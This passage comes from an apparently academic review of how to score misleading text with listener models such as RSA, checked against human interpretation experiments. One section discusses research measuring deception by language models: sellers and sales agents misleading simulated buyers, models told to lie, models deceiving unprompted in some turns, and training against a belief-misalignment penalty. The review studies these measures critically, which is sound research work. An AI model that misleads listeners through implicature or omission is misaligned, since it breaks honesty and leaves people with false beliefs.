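The formal model also treats the facts as independent. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that this leaves out a kind of mistake, since a buyer who hears, truthfully, that a house has many bathrooms may wrongly infer that it has many bedrooms. Because their listener cannot make that inference, a seller who states only true facts can only bring the listener closer to the truth, so the formal model cannot represent paltering.

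The paper compares two scores based on the listener's beliefs:

Deceptive regret = (1/n) × Σ ‖bₜ − bₜ₋₁‖

Belief misalignment = (1/n) × (‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖)

Here n is the number of turns the speaker takes, bₜ is the list of the listener's beliefs after turn t, and φ is the list of facts, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences across all the facts. Regret measures how much the listener's beliefs move, in any direction. Misalignment measures how much further the beliefs are from the facts at the end than at the start. Because of the division by n, a conversation that does the same damage over twice as many turns gets half the score.

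One of the paper's examples shows why the direction matters. A buyer starts by believing a house has all five features, when it has only three. The seller answers every question honestly, and after three turns the buyer has all five facts right. The distance has fallen from 2 to 0, so misalignment is −2 ÷ 3, or −0.67. Regret is 2, near the top of its usual range for this task, because the buyer's beliefs changed a lot.

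Twenty annotators rated the deceptiveness of 60 dialogues, 15 from each of the four tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Belief misalignment correlated most strongly with their ratings (0.788), followed by deceptive regret (0.738). The other three metrics came from a language model acting as a judge: the share of utterances it called deceptive (0.672), the share it called false (0.609), and its own rating of deceptiveness (0.584). With only 60 dialogues, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, so belief misalignment's lead over regret could easily be due to chance.

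For the scores in these results, a language model estimated the listener's beliefs from each dialogue, in place of the naive listener. The score can therefore register implicature. In one example, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the sales agent talks about its "vibrant, responsive panel". The laptop has no touchscreen, but the customer comes to believe that it does. The judge model flags no utterances as deceptive, while belief misalignment is 0.6.

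However, the score depends on how well a language model simulates a reader, and another of the paper's examples is less reassuring. A charity worker talks to a donor at length about a planned kitchen in Kenya and avoids mentioning that the charity hasn't yet helped 100 children. Abdulhai and colleagues present the misalignment score of 0.25 as a success in detecting deception by omission. But according to the listed beliefs, the donor thought from the start that the charity had helped 100 children, so this belief adds nothing to the score, which comes entirely from two other errors. By the end, the donor supposedly believes that the charity has high administrative costs, which is false, and no longer believes in the kitchen, even though the worker has been describing it all along.

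In the house task, five of eight models had higher misalignment scores when told to be honest with the buyer than when told to lie. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.75 with the honest instruction and 0.47 with the instruction to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the models may overcorrect. Alternatively, the score may partly reflect something other than how misleading the seller was.

The published averages are also hard to interpret, because the researchers rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1. Raw misalignment in the house task generally ranges from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear over that range, a conversation that left the buyer as accurate as before would score 0.67. The task's average of 0.42 would then mean that buyers ended up closer to the facts on average. The models tested are also old, including GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, all from 2024 or earlier.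 The finding that models deceived in about 26% of turns without being told to is therefore weak evidence about current models.

Researchers can ask people directly what they believe instead of simulating a listener. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) uses the second kind of measure, belief in a chosen false proposition. It tested whether crowdworkers rated false statements as less accurate after reading language models' replies. The replies contradicted the statement explicitly, contradicted it only indirectly, affirmed it and then pushed back indirectly, or simply affirmed it. Most forms of pushback did not reliably convey that the statement was wrong. This method needs new participants for every text, and it can miss false beliefs that nobody thought to ask about.

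### Misleading without intent

All these scores leave out the speaker's intention. Skyrms, Fallis and Lewis replace the false belief in the traditional definition of deception with a loss of accuracy, and the intention with a benefit to the sender. *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* gives a version in which a signal is deceptive if it lowers the receiver's log score and benefits the sender. The benefit can be a purely mechanical reward that makes the sender produce the signal more often, whether the sender is a person, a firefly or a trained model.

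A score that requires neither intent to deceive nor a benefit to the sender will flag innocent people. *Formalizing Deception*, which defines deception only by its effect on beliefs, acknowledges that "inconvenient truths" may count as deceptive. For example, an innocent murder suspect who truthfully admits to being the last person seen with the victim makes the investigator's beliefs about who did it less accurate, while one who invents a convincing alibi makes them more accurate. Requiring a benefit to the sender would clear the first suspect, who gains nothing from the admission.

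But benefit is an imperfect substitute for intention. Fallis and Lewis describe a game in which a misleading signal earns the sender 4 points, compared with 0 if the receiver knew the truth. Skyrms's definition counts this as a benefit. Yet the sender could have earned 12 with a signal that conveyed nothing, so the misleading signal may have been a mistake. Martínez argues in *Deception as Cooperation* that definitions of this kind can also classify perfectly cooperative communication as deceptive.

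A definition based on accuracy also has trouble with receivers who have learned to expect deception. In the essay's example, a predator imitates a firefly's mating flash, and a firefly that sees it concludes that a mate is nearby. At first, the flash lowers the firefly's probability for a predator from 1/6 to zero. Once the species has adapted, the same flash raises it to 1/3, because the firefly now knows that predators flash too. The predator still eats the firefly, even though the signal has made the firefly's beliefs more accurate. In their first paper, Fallis and Lewis accepted that the flash was then no longer deceptive. Their later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, proposed a new account of what signals mean, on which the imitation does mislead.

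The simplest reply to the objection about intention is that the score measures only how misleading a text is, not whether its writer deceived anyone. AI researchers have begun to separate the two. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a stick insect is very good at causing false beliefs but is not a good example of strategic deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) uses "behavioral deception" for misleading output that results from a model's training or architecture rather than from pursuing a goal. In philosophy, *functional analysis of human deception* goes further and argues that even humans sometimes deceive others while intending not to mislead them.

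A score can also account for what the speaker knew without considering what they intended. In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) model a sender who incurs separate penalties for lying and deceiving. The lying penalty grows with the distance between the sender's report and the literally correct one. The deception penalty grows with the square of the gap between the receiver's resulting expectation and the sender's own. A sender who passes on bad information in good faith incurs no deception penalty if the receiver comes to share the sender's mistaken estimate. Applying this to a language model would require knowing what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* reports that this can be hard to establish, since a prompt sometimes seems to change a model's beliefs instead of getting it to lie.

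Bertomeu and Cheynel's model also suggests how speakers might respond to such penalties. A heavier penalty for lying makes the sender exaggerate less, but it also makes the reports less informative, because even literally correct wording is an imperfect guide to the facts. A heavier penalty for deception makes the reports more informative but also more exaggerated, though a rational receiver can predict the exaggeration and discount it. Abdulhai and colleagues have used belief misalignment as a penalty in training. This cut a small Llama model's misalignment score in the house task to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version, while task success fell from 0.53 to 0.40. A model trained this way learns to avoid misleading one simulated listener, so a reader who interprets the text differently could still form a false belief.

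## Choosing between a literal and a pragmatic reference reader

The literal listener, L0, needs fewer assumptions as a reference reader than the pragmatic listener, L1. Two people who agree on the prior and on what the words mean will get the same L0 posterior, without having to agree on what else the writer could have said or how carefully writers choose among those options. But a true sentence never lowers the probability L0 assigns to the true state, because it never rules that state out. We therefore can't use L0's log score to detect paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements.

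The same thing happens when a speaker leaves something out. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, give the example of someone who answers "Do you have siblings?" with "I have a brother". Suppose the speaker has a brother and a sister, and the hearer initially thinks "one brother", "one sister" and "one of each" are equally likely. L0's probability for "one of each" rises from 1/3 to 1/2. In L1's model, a speaker with one of each can mention the brother, the sister or both, and mentioning both is twice as informative as mentioning only one. Such a speaker says only "I have a brother" a quarter of the time, so L1's probability for "one of each" falls to 1/5. Most people would call the answer misleading, which fits L1's result better than L0's.

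The pragmatic reader, L1, would be the obvious choice if it described how everybody reads. If many people read differently, using L1 will mean blaming writers for beliefs that few of their readers hold. L1 is also no better than the literal reader, L0, for some kinds of talk.

### When the words say the opposite

Someone who paid 50 dollars for a kettle complains that it cost 10,000 dollars. Hardly anyone would believe the figure, but L0, the literal listener, gives a price of 50 dollars zero probability because the sentence is false at that price. S1, the pragmatic speaker, therefore never says "10,000" about a 50-dollar kettle, so L1, the pragmatic listener, also gives 50 dollars zero probability. *(RSA)2* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) proves that the standard pragmatic listener gives zero probability to any meaning the words literally exclude. In its example of irony,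 someone says "The weather is amazing" during a blizzard, and this listener concludes that the weather is amazing despite the blizzard. The log score is minus infinity in both examples, so by this measure a harmless joke is infinitely more misleading than the flatmate's remark.

The million-dollar-coffee model avoids this by having the listener infer what the speaker wants to convey, such as annoyance at the price. Its drawback is that the modeller has to list the possible motives afresh for each setting. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues instead have the listener consider which rhetorical strategy the speaker is using, such as irony, hyperbole or plain literal speech. Each strategy r has a function f that says how well an utterance fits a state under that strategy, and f takes the place of literal truth in the formula for L0:

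L0(s | u, r) ∝ f(r, s, u) × P(s)

The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be divided by their total. The speaker and the pragmatic listener then follow as usual, once for each strategy, and a weighted average combines the results:

L1(s | u) = Σ L1(s | u, r) × P(r | u)

The word "amazing" fits only amazing weather under the literal strategy, but it fits terrible weather under irony. A listener who thinks irony is 90% likely will therefore give terrible weather a probability of 0.9, and if the weather is terrible, the log score is a mild −0.11. This result depends almost entirely on the 90%, which the modeller has to supply because the listener doesn't calculate it by reasoning about the speaker.

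The researchers tested the method on existing data about how people interpret prices and remarks about the weather. For prices, they gave each of four strategies a probability of one quarter. The model's probabilities differed from people's by 0.047 on average, slightly more than the 0.044 for an earlier model that reasons about the speaker's feelings. For the weather, the new model did slightly better, at 0.123 against 0.128, but it relied more on human data. A small neural network learned f from people's interpretations, and the researchers took the probability of irony from people's own judgements.

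The repair makes plain statements harder to interpret. If someone says that a kettle costs 51 dollars, the model assigns a one in four chance to understatement and some probability to much higher prices. A version built on two small language models from 2024 had a similar problem. In 25 ironic scenarios, it gave the intended meaning a probability above 0.8, compared with 0.48 for the language model alone. But in 25 sincere scenarios, the variant with the best overall results gave the intended meaning only 0.77, compared with 0.95 for the language model alone, because the language model often treated sincere remarks as possibly ironic. Reasoning about the speaker also contributed little. Replacing the language model's prior over meanings with a uniform one lowered the pragmatic listener's probability for the right answer by about 40%.

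A score built this way could also penalize lies too lightly. If a seller claims that a 50-dollar kettle costs 500, a model that allows for hyperbole will remove some of the penalty even though the buyer believed the lie. In a news report or a chatbot's answer to a factual question, where irony is uncommon, giving non-literal strategies a small probability would prevent infinite penalties without reducing the others much.

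### How far people reason

For ordinary implicatures, the choice of listener depends on whether readers draw them. In *Some Differences in Some*, Heyman and Schaeken (2015) asked first-year psychology students in Leuven to judge whether 20 sentences like "Some oaks are trees" were true or false. All oaks are trees, so anyone who takes "some" to imply "not all" should answer "false". About 45% of the students nearly always answered "false", 34% nearly always answered "true", and 21% switched between the two. Students who answered quickly were more likely to be in the "true" group, which took "some" literally.

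This is direct evidence that people differ in how they interpret "some", the word the flatmate used. But the students already knew that all oaks are trees, so the experiment measured whether they accepted a sentence, not what they would come to believe from it. Someone who accepts "Some oaks are trees" might still expect a cookie to be left after hearing the flatmate.

Reference games come closer to measuring belief, because the listener has to work out something they don't know. Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, showed players three figures and a message from someone trying to pick out one of them. In an easy round, the figures might be a robot in a red hat, a green monster in a red hat and a purple monster in a blue hat, and the message "red hat". Players know the sender has no message for "robot". A sender who meant the green monster could have said "green monster",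 so the robot is the better guess.

In a hard round, the message is "green monster", and the choices are a green monster in a red hat, a green monster in a blue hat, and a robot in a red hat. Each monster fits two messages, so counting messages doesn't help. The player has to notice that "blue hat" would have identified one monster uniquely, while "red hat" could also have meant the robot. A sender who meant the monster in the blue hat would have said "blue hat", so the message must mean the one in the red hat.

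L0 can only guess between two figures in either kind of round, while L1 can solve both kinds. A listener model that assumes the sender picks a true message at random can solve the easy rounds but not the hard ones. In the cookie game, this is the listener with an alpha of 0, which gave "all four" a probability of 0.14.

The 51 players included in the analysis chose the right figure 77% of the time in easy rounds and 57% in hard ones. The predictions of an RSA model with only pragmatic speakers and listeners had a correlation of 0.997 with the average choices. But Franke and Degen estimated that only 14% of listeners were fully pragmatic, while 56% were intermediate and 30% literal. The data favoured this mixture over a population in which 95% of listeners were pragmatic by more than 30 billion to one. The purely pragmatic model still fitted the averages because averaging hid the differences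 between listeners, just as a group of half risk-lovers and half risk-avoiders looks indifferent to risk although none of its members is.

Speakers were much more uniform. In a matching experiment, about 84% chose messages as S1 does. Writers may therefore choose words more carefully than most readers interpret them, which supports the objection that L1 is too demanding.

A larger replication, *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (Mayn and Demberg, 2026), found more pragmatic listeners. It replaced the original pictures with coloured shapes, because the pictures had made the easy rounds easier in ways unrelated to reasoning about the sender. Of 254 players, 86 looked literal, 67 intermediate and 101 pragmatic. Players who scored higher on tests of logical reasoning, or of understanding other people's thoughts and feelings, solved more rounds.

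The intermediate group is the least convincing. Of the 48 members whose explanations researchers could classify, only 21 described reasoning that worked in the easy round and guessing in the hard one. None of the players described counting the messages open to a sender who chose at random. The category may describe how well people do without explaining how they do it.

These games also gave people dozens of rounds to practise. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (2021) points out that Frank and Goodman's original experiment gave each person one round, and that only about 17% of the situations required pragmatic reasoning. Follow-up studies of those situations found little sign of such reasoning. Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, suggest that people start with a strategy that takes little effort and try a more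 demanding one only when the first keeps failing. In their experiment, people who kept looking for a solution longer did better at the game. If they are right, the same person's depth of reasoning can vary, and they might skim a headline like L0 but read a contract like L1.

### Readers who adjust to the speaker

How far a reader reasons also depends on who they think chose the words. Mayn and colleagues had people play only the easy rounds, spreading 100 points over the three figures. They told half the players that the messages came from another adult and half that they came from a four-year-old. The correct figure received 70.8 points on average with an adult sender and 57.3 with a child. The story about the children had involved an alien, which might have affected the answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the alien, the gap narrowed to 70.7 against 62.2. Even with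 an adult sender, about 41% of players explained their answer as a guess.

To model this, the researchers have the listener assign a probability λ to the speaker being fully rational, and the rest to the speaker choosing true messages at random:

P(u | s) = λ × S1(u | s) + (1 − λ) × S0(u | s)

Here S1 is the rational speaker, who always makes the best choice, and S0 is the random speaker. Suppose λ is 0.8 in the cookie game. If Alex ate all four, the rational speaker never says "some" and the random one says it half the time, so the listener expects "some" with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. As before, this gives "all four" a probability of about 0.03.

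The model doesn't explain why many people gave the correct figure half the points. Even with λ at zero, it predicts two thirds. Mayn and colleagues think these players were mostly reading literally themselves, and weren't reasoning about the child.

For text written by AI systems, λ would have to reflect how readers think a chatbot chooses its words. A reader who thinks it chooses them carelessly should draw weaker implicatures from "some" in its answers than from "some" in a colleague's email, so the same wording would mislead this reader less.

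### The Bounded Pragmatic Listener

Pranava Madhyastha's Bounded Pragmatic Listener, from *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (May 2026), tries to build human limitations into the listener itself. It has three of them:

- Depth, k, is how far the reader reasons about the speaker. At 0 the reader takes a claim at face value, at 1 asks why someone would say it, and at 2 also considers what the speaker wants people to think others believe.
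- Prior compression, β, is how much of their earlier knowledge the reader keeps. A low β pulls the prior towards 50%.
- Memory sampling, N, is how many similar claims the reader recalls for comparison. Vivid, repeated and recent ones come to mind most easily, and they dominate when N is small.

For example, a reader may start out 90% sure of a claim from a fully credible source. The compression formula gives this prior a weight of β ÷ (β + 1) and assigns the remaining weight to an even split of 50%. The reader therefore uses 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70%, when β is 1, and almost the full 90% when β is 100. Less credible sources pull the figure further towards 50%.

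Madhyastha tested the model on 5,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, and compared the simulated reader's belief in each claim with the rating. The correlation was 0.526. Raising the depth from 1 to 2 left it at 0.526, and a much larger memory sample raised it only to 0.528. Removing the compression lowered it to 0.462. The test gives only weak evidence that depth doesn't matter, because about 92% of the claims were plain assertions, with no "the senator says" or "experts believe" for a deeper reader to think about.

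On the 427 claims that did attribute something to someone, depth made a large difference, but more depth didn't always help. The average gap between belief and rating was 0.450 at depth 0, 0.510 at depth 1 and 0.340 at depth 2. The depth-1 reader did slightly worse than answering "50%" every time, which would have given a gap of 0.5. Madhyastha attributes this to the reader counting a person's support for a claim as evidence without considering what that person stands to gain. The paper warns that teaching people to notice attribution without teaching them to question motives could make them easier to fool.

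The experiment can't support that warning, because it involved no human readers. It compared simulated beliefs with fact-checkers' verdicts, which shows how accurate each simulated reader was, but not whether any real person reasons the same way or forms the same beliefs. The reported significance tests also compare plain with attributed claims separately for each reader, so none tests whether depth 1 is worse than depth 0.

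A more basic problem for scoring misleading text is that the model's only two states are "the claim is true" and "the claim is false", so it can't represent what the claim implies. The test also counted PolitiFact's "half-true" ratings as true, although they probably include many misleading truths. A simulated reader who was completely misled by such a claim would have received the highest score. The three limits could still be useful in a listener whose states describe the world, as in the cookie game.

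### Mixing the levels

If readers differ, a score can use several listeners and weight each by how common it is. The table shows this score for "some" when Alex ate all four cookies, with an alpha of 1 for the pragmatic listener.

| Listener | Probability of "all four" | Change in log score | Share in Franke and Degen | Share in Mayn and Demberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.25 | +0.22 | 30% | 34% |
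| Intermediate | 0.14 | −0.34 | 56% | 26% |
| Pragmatic | 0.0625 | −1.16 | 14% | 40% |

The average change in log score is −0.28 with the first set of shares and −0.48 with the second. Both are negative, so the remark misleads on average, which L0 alone would not show. Both drops are much smaller than the drop under L1.

Averaging the three listeners' probabilities before taking the logarithm gives −0.31 with the second set of shares, whereas averaging their scores gives −0.48. Because the logarithm is concave, averaging the probabilities first never gives a lower result and usually gives a higher one. It also treats the audience as a single reader with everyone's beliefs blended together. Real beliefs belong to separate people, so averaging the scores makes more sense. Reporting each listener's score separately is better still, because it shows that about a third of readers end up slightly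 better informed while the rest are misled. The Bounded Pragmatic Listener does something similar with nine simulated readers, treating the variance of their beliefs as a prediction of how much people will disagree about a claim.

The mixture's weak point is its shares of each listener type, which come from games with monsters and coloured shapes. Franke and Degen leave open whether a person has the same type in other tasks. A mixture also can't account for irony or hyperbole, because all three listeners assign zero probability to any state that the literal meaning excludes.

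Some linguists would object to including L0. Unger and Buschmeier (2025), in *Conversational Implicatures*, work in relevance theory, which holds that hearers look for an interpretation that tells them enough to be worth the effort, starting with whatever comes to mind most easily. Suppose Peter offers Mary coffee, and she replies that she doesn't want energising drinks at this time of day. On Grice's account, Mary expects Peter to assume that she is answering his question, and so to supply the premise that coffee is an energising drink. S1, however, chooses words for L0, a hearer who never looks beyond their literal meaning. Unger and Buschmeier call this a "naive speaker", suited to a reference game but not to real conversation.

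They also deny that hearers work out a complete literal meaning before enriching it. When Lisa turns down an invitation to supper by saying "I've eaten", her host understands at once that she has had a proper meal that evening. Taken strictly, the words could mean only that she has eaten at some time in her life, which everyone already knew. If Lisa has had nothing since breakfast, her host now believes something false, but the utterance would leave the beliefs of a strictly literal L0 unchanged.

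RSA can reasonably be defended against this objection. For Degen, L0 is only a device, and a calculation can give good predictions without copying each step of people's thinking. That defense doesn't work if L0 is the reference reader, because L0 then has to stand for a person. The Leuven students who accepted "Some oaks are trees" show that people can take "some" literally, but relevance theory can also explain their answers, since inferring "not all" may not have been worth the effort to them. They would presumably still understand that Lisa had eaten that evening, so a realistic literal reader would have to fill in times, places and references as everyone does, and skip only the inferences that some people skip.

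A modeller who uses relevance theory still has to decide which inferences those are. In Unger and Buschmeier's own probabilistic model, the researcher writes out the candidate interpretations by hand and decides the order in which they come to mind.

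## How well the models predict human interpretation

A misleadingness score computed from a listener model is only useful if real readers end up with roughly the beliefs the model gives them. The best-known evidence that they do is a one-page paper in *Science* by Frank and Goodman. They recruited 745 Americans online and showed each of them three objects that differed in two features, such as colour and shape. In the speaker group, 206 people bet on which word a speaker would use for a marked object. In the listener group, 263 people read a single word, such as "blue", and divided $100 in bets among the objects it might refer to. The other 276 people imagined hearing a word they didn't know and bet on which object it referred to. Frank and Goodman used these bets as the prior, which in this game is how likely a speaker is to mention each object.

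The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with speakers' average bets and 0.99 with listeners' average bets, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit. Frank and Goodman had set alpha to 1 rather than fitting it to the data. The prior alone predicted the listeners' bets poorly, with a correlation of only 0.19.

However, the listener result is based on about 21 averages, one for each of three objects in seven arrangements, and many were easy to predict. If only one object is blue, anyone who knows the word "blue" will bet on that object. Excluding the predictions of 0% and 100% lowered the correlation to 0.87.

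### What reasoning about the speaker adds

RSA could fit these bets well even if listeners never thought about the speaker. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos et al.) tests this possibility by comparing RSA with a literal listener, who rules out the objects the word doesn't fit and otherwise follows the measured prior. Every object in the game has exactly two true one-word descriptions, so this baseline makes the same predictions as RSA with an alpha of 0.

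In the first experiment, 1,098 listeners each played one round in one of 24 conditions. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the listeners' choices.

| Rounds included | RSA | Literal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Without predictions of 0 and 100% | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Only those where the models disagree | 0.69 | 0.84 |

RSA did significantly worse than the baseline in all three rows. The first two rows also show how much the easy predictions inflate a correlation.

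One set of objects, a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot, has the same structure as the earlier example of the blue square and the blue circle. If the objects are equally likely beforehand and the word is "blue", RSA again gives the favoured object, the blue boot, a probability of 60%. In the experiment, 49% of listeners chose the blue boot, about what guessing between the two blue objects would produce.

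RSA sometimes predicted the most popular choice only because the prior outweighed the model's pragmatic reasoning. In one case, the objects were two identical blue boots and a blue mitt, and the word was again "blue". Reasoning about the speaker favours the boots, because someone who meant the mitt would probably have said "mitt". With equal priors, RSA would give the mitt only 24%. But the mitt stands out, and 69% of people chose it when they had no usable word. Using that 69% as the prior raises RSA's prediction to 58%. The baseline predicted 69%, and 79% of listeners chose the mitt.

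The researchers found some pragmatic behaviour in two further experiments. In one, they tried to make people care about the answer by saying that a supervillain had planted a bomb in their city. When the word was a colour, 64% and 61% of listeners in the two experiments chose the object that pragmatic reasoning favours, compared with only 45% and 37% when it was a shape. RSA does not explain this difference. The researchers suggest that people expect a noun when someone names an object in one word, so an adjective like "blue" is odd enough to make them think. Overall, they found evidence of reasoning about the speaker in two of the 24 conditions.

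The baseline's accuracy may be somewhat inflated, because the people who supplied the prior knew that someone was trying to communicate with them, and their choices may already reflect some thinking about speakers. A single word about a mitt is also a limited form of communication. Still, speakers did choose informative words, as RSA predicts, so listeners could have relied on this but mostly didn't. Someone who reads a text once, by an author they don't know, is arguably closer to these one-round players than to players who get dozens of rounds to practise.

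### What the speaker has seen

The evidence is better for "some", a word people have had a lifetime to learn. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, gave 50 people short stories. In one, three letters arrive at Laura's company, where letters almost always contain checks. Laura says on the phone that she has looked at one, two or all three letters, depending on the version, and that some of the letters have checks inside. Participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of checks before and after reading what she said. They also bet on whether Laura knew the exact number.

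When Laura had looked at all three letters, people bet much less on three checks than on two. When she had looked at only one or two letters, the difference disappeared. RSA predicts this, as it predicts no implicature from a flatmate who saw only crumbs. A listener who took "some" to mean "not all" regardless of what the speaker knew would have bet the same way in every case.

A second experiment, with 50 people, replaced "some" with number words to test a finer prediction. Suppose Laura has looked at two of three letters and says that one of the letters has a check inside. She would have said "two" if both had contained checks, so a total of three is unlikely. But the letter she hasn't opened may well contain a check, so the total could easily be two. As predicted, people bet significantly less on three checks than on one, but not significantly less on two than on one.

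These comparisons exclude participants' answers when their bets about Laura's knowledge didn't match the story, which removed 45 of the 150 answers in the first experiment. Many people evidently suspected that Laura knew more than she had seen, since they bet $35 on average that she knew the exact number after she had looked at two letters. Excluding these answers makes sense when testing whether knowledge matters, but a score for real texts has to cover readers who misjudge what the writer knows. Goodman and Stuhlmüller also ran an analysis that included everyone and used each person's own bets about the letters and Laura's knowledge, and the model fitted about equally well.

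### From group averages to one reader

Across the two experiments, the model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the average bets. This figure covers at most 36 averages (nine conditions with four possible answers each), and the literal meaning alone settles 14 of them. For example, when Laura says "some", nobody who believes her should bet on zero checks.

Goodman and Stuhlmüller also chose two of the model's parameters to match these same averages. The best-fitting alpha was 3.4, and the best-fitting prior probability that a letter contains a check was 62%, which is low for something that "almost always" happens. With only two adjustable parameters, the model could not have matched every possible pattern of bets. But the 0.96 measures how well the model fits the data it was tuned to, and there are no bets to tune it to when it is applied to a new text.

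The choice of alpha strongly affects the listener's log score. Suppose Laura has looked at all three letters and misleads her listener by saying "some" when all three contain checks. With the fitted values, the pragmatic listener gives the truth a probability of about 0.8%. Lowering alpha to 1 with the same prior raises this to about 8%. That seven-point difference is smaller than the model's typical error of about nine points, so bets of this kind are a poor guide to which value of alpha is right. But the listener's log score is 2.3 lower with the higher alpha, twice the drop that the flatmate's remark caused in the cookie game.

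A model's fit to average responses is also weak evidence of how well it predicts individuals. When Goodman and Stuhlmüller compared the model with one participant at a time, the median correlation was 0.75, so the model fit half the participants less well than that. Even that fit relied on asking each participant for their prior, which someone scoring a published text usually can't do. Similarly, in Franke and Degen's monster game, a purely pragmatic model matched the average responses even though few players were fully pragmatic.

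### From a probability to an answer

Experiments measure a listener's posterior only indirectly, through bets, ratings or "true" or "false" answers. Researchers therefore need a linking function, an assumption about how the model's probabilities turn into these responses. The simplest is that someone who gives a state a probability of 6% will bet $6 of their $100 on it.

When Goodman and Stuhlmüller analysed all their participants, they assumed that bets are proportional to probabilities raised to some power, and fitted the power to the data. In the cookie game, L1 gives "all four" a probability of 0.0625 after hearing "some". This listener bets about $6 on "all four" if the power is 1, about $13 if it is one half, and about $1 if it is 2. A small bet could therefore come from a listener with a high alpha or from one who bets disproportionately on the most likely outcome.

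The researchers also changed bets of $0 to $1 and bets of $100 to $99, because their betting page encouraged people to round small amounts down to nothing. This was sensible, since few people who bet nothing on a state think it impossible. But the change leaves the experiment unable to distinguish a belief of 1% from one of 0.01%, which differ by 4.6 in log score.

"True" or "false" answers are harder still to interpret. Degen describes two competing ways to link them to the model. In one, people are more likely to answer "true" the more probable it is that the pragmatic speaker would say the sentence. The other uses the pragmatic listener's probabilities. For "Alex ate some of the cookies" when Alex ate all four, the speaker's probability is 0.2 and the listener's is 0.0625. The Leuven students who called "Some oaks are trees" false may have been judging that it is an odd thing to say, or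 reporting what they would infer from it. Degen considers the choice of link an open question, both here and for most common measures in the field.

### Why "some" is a poor guide to other words

Words ordered by strength, such as "some" and "all" or "warm" and "hot", form a scale. The weaker word on any scale should in principle suggest that the stronger one doesn't apply, but how often people draw this inference varies widely between pairs. Linguists call this variation scalar diversity.

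*Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (2023) combines inference rates for 148 pairs, such as "sometimes" and "always", from four datasets. All the rates come from experiments in which people chose between two answers. In one dataset, everyone inferred "not always" from "sometimes", but only 4% inferred "not hideous" from "ugly". According to *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), "warm" also suggests "not hot" only weakly and inconsistently. *Scalar implicature rates vary within and across adjectival scales* (Aparicio and Ronai, 2023) studied pairs such as "old" and "ancient" and found that the rate for a single pair changes with the surrounding sentence.

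Basic RSA does not predict this variety. In the student game, where either all or only some of the students passed, L1 assigned a probability of 0.25 to the outcome that all had passed after "some". Replacing only the words, with "ugly" for "some" and "hideous" for "all", again gives 0.25. The modeller has to change something besides the words to get different answers.

Differences in the listener's prior may explain why rates differ between word pairs. Suppose L0 gives the two possibilities equal prior probability. If L1's prior that the stronger word applies is 90%, hearing the weaker word lowers it to 75%. If L1's prior is 10%, it falls to under 4%. A modeller who can pick a new prior for each pair can therefore reproduce almost any rate, so a good fit would show little unless someone had measured the priors separately. *Predicting scalar diversity in a Bayesian model of pragmatic inference*,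 by Sun, Breheny and colleagues, describes a plan to collect data on priors first, then use them in a version of RSA where the listener is unsure exactly what each word means.

Other explanations involve factors besides the prior. As the title of *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* suggests, listeners may draw the inference more readily when they expect the stronger word as an alternative. The question under discussion also seems to matter, but the paper reports that its prominence is related to inference rates only for word pairs in which neither word names a fixed extreme.

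Inference rates are also hard to link to the beliefs an utterance induces in each listener. If 40% of people say they would infer "not ancient" from "old", perhaps everyone is mildly inclined to believe it, or perhaps 40% are convinced and the rest haven't thought of it.

When used for scoring, a model adjusted to fit "some" may predict implicatures that readers don't draw. Suppose a reviewer describes a hideous hotel room as "ugly". With the student game's settings, L1 would cut the probability that the room is hideous from 50% to 25%, and the score would count the review as misleading, even though hardly anyone in the experiment inferred "not hideous" from "ugly".

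### "Just as good as boys"

Some statements may mislead through word order alone. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" literally means that the two groups are equal, but its word order makes boys the standard. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who are better at noticing this implication are also more likely to believe it.

In their first experiment, 597 Americans read a short report about a study that found no difference between girls' and boys' math scores. Half read that girls do as well as boys, and the other half read that boys do as well as girls. They then had to choose which gender was naturally more skilled at math. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, 71% cited one of the statements of equality.

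| Wording | Chose boys, among those who cited a statement | Chose boys, among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Girls do as well as boys | 51% | 77% |
| Boys do as well as girls | 29% | 35% |

Basic RSA cannot explain these results because the two wordings are true in the same situations, which is also why it cannot separate "can" from "has the ability to". The modeller must also assume that speakers tend to put the group they consider better second. Suppose that speakers who think boys are better say "girls are as good as boys" 80% of the time, and speakers who think girls are better say it 20% of the time. A listener who hears this sentence and considers the two kinds of speaker equally common will then be 80% sure that the speaker thinks boys are better.

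Holmes and colleagues tested whether people can reason this way, but did not fit a model of this kind. Participants read about two invented groups and about journalists who privately believed stereotypes about them. Depending on the question, they had to say which wording a journalist with a given belief would choose or infer the journalist's belief from the wording. People who had chosen the group in second position as better at math got 80% of these questions right, compared with 70% for the others. Two further experiments comparing children from different Canadian provinces or American states found a similar gap, 83% to 75%. This gap remained after the researchers accounted for other abilities, such as reflective thinking and reading people's emotions.

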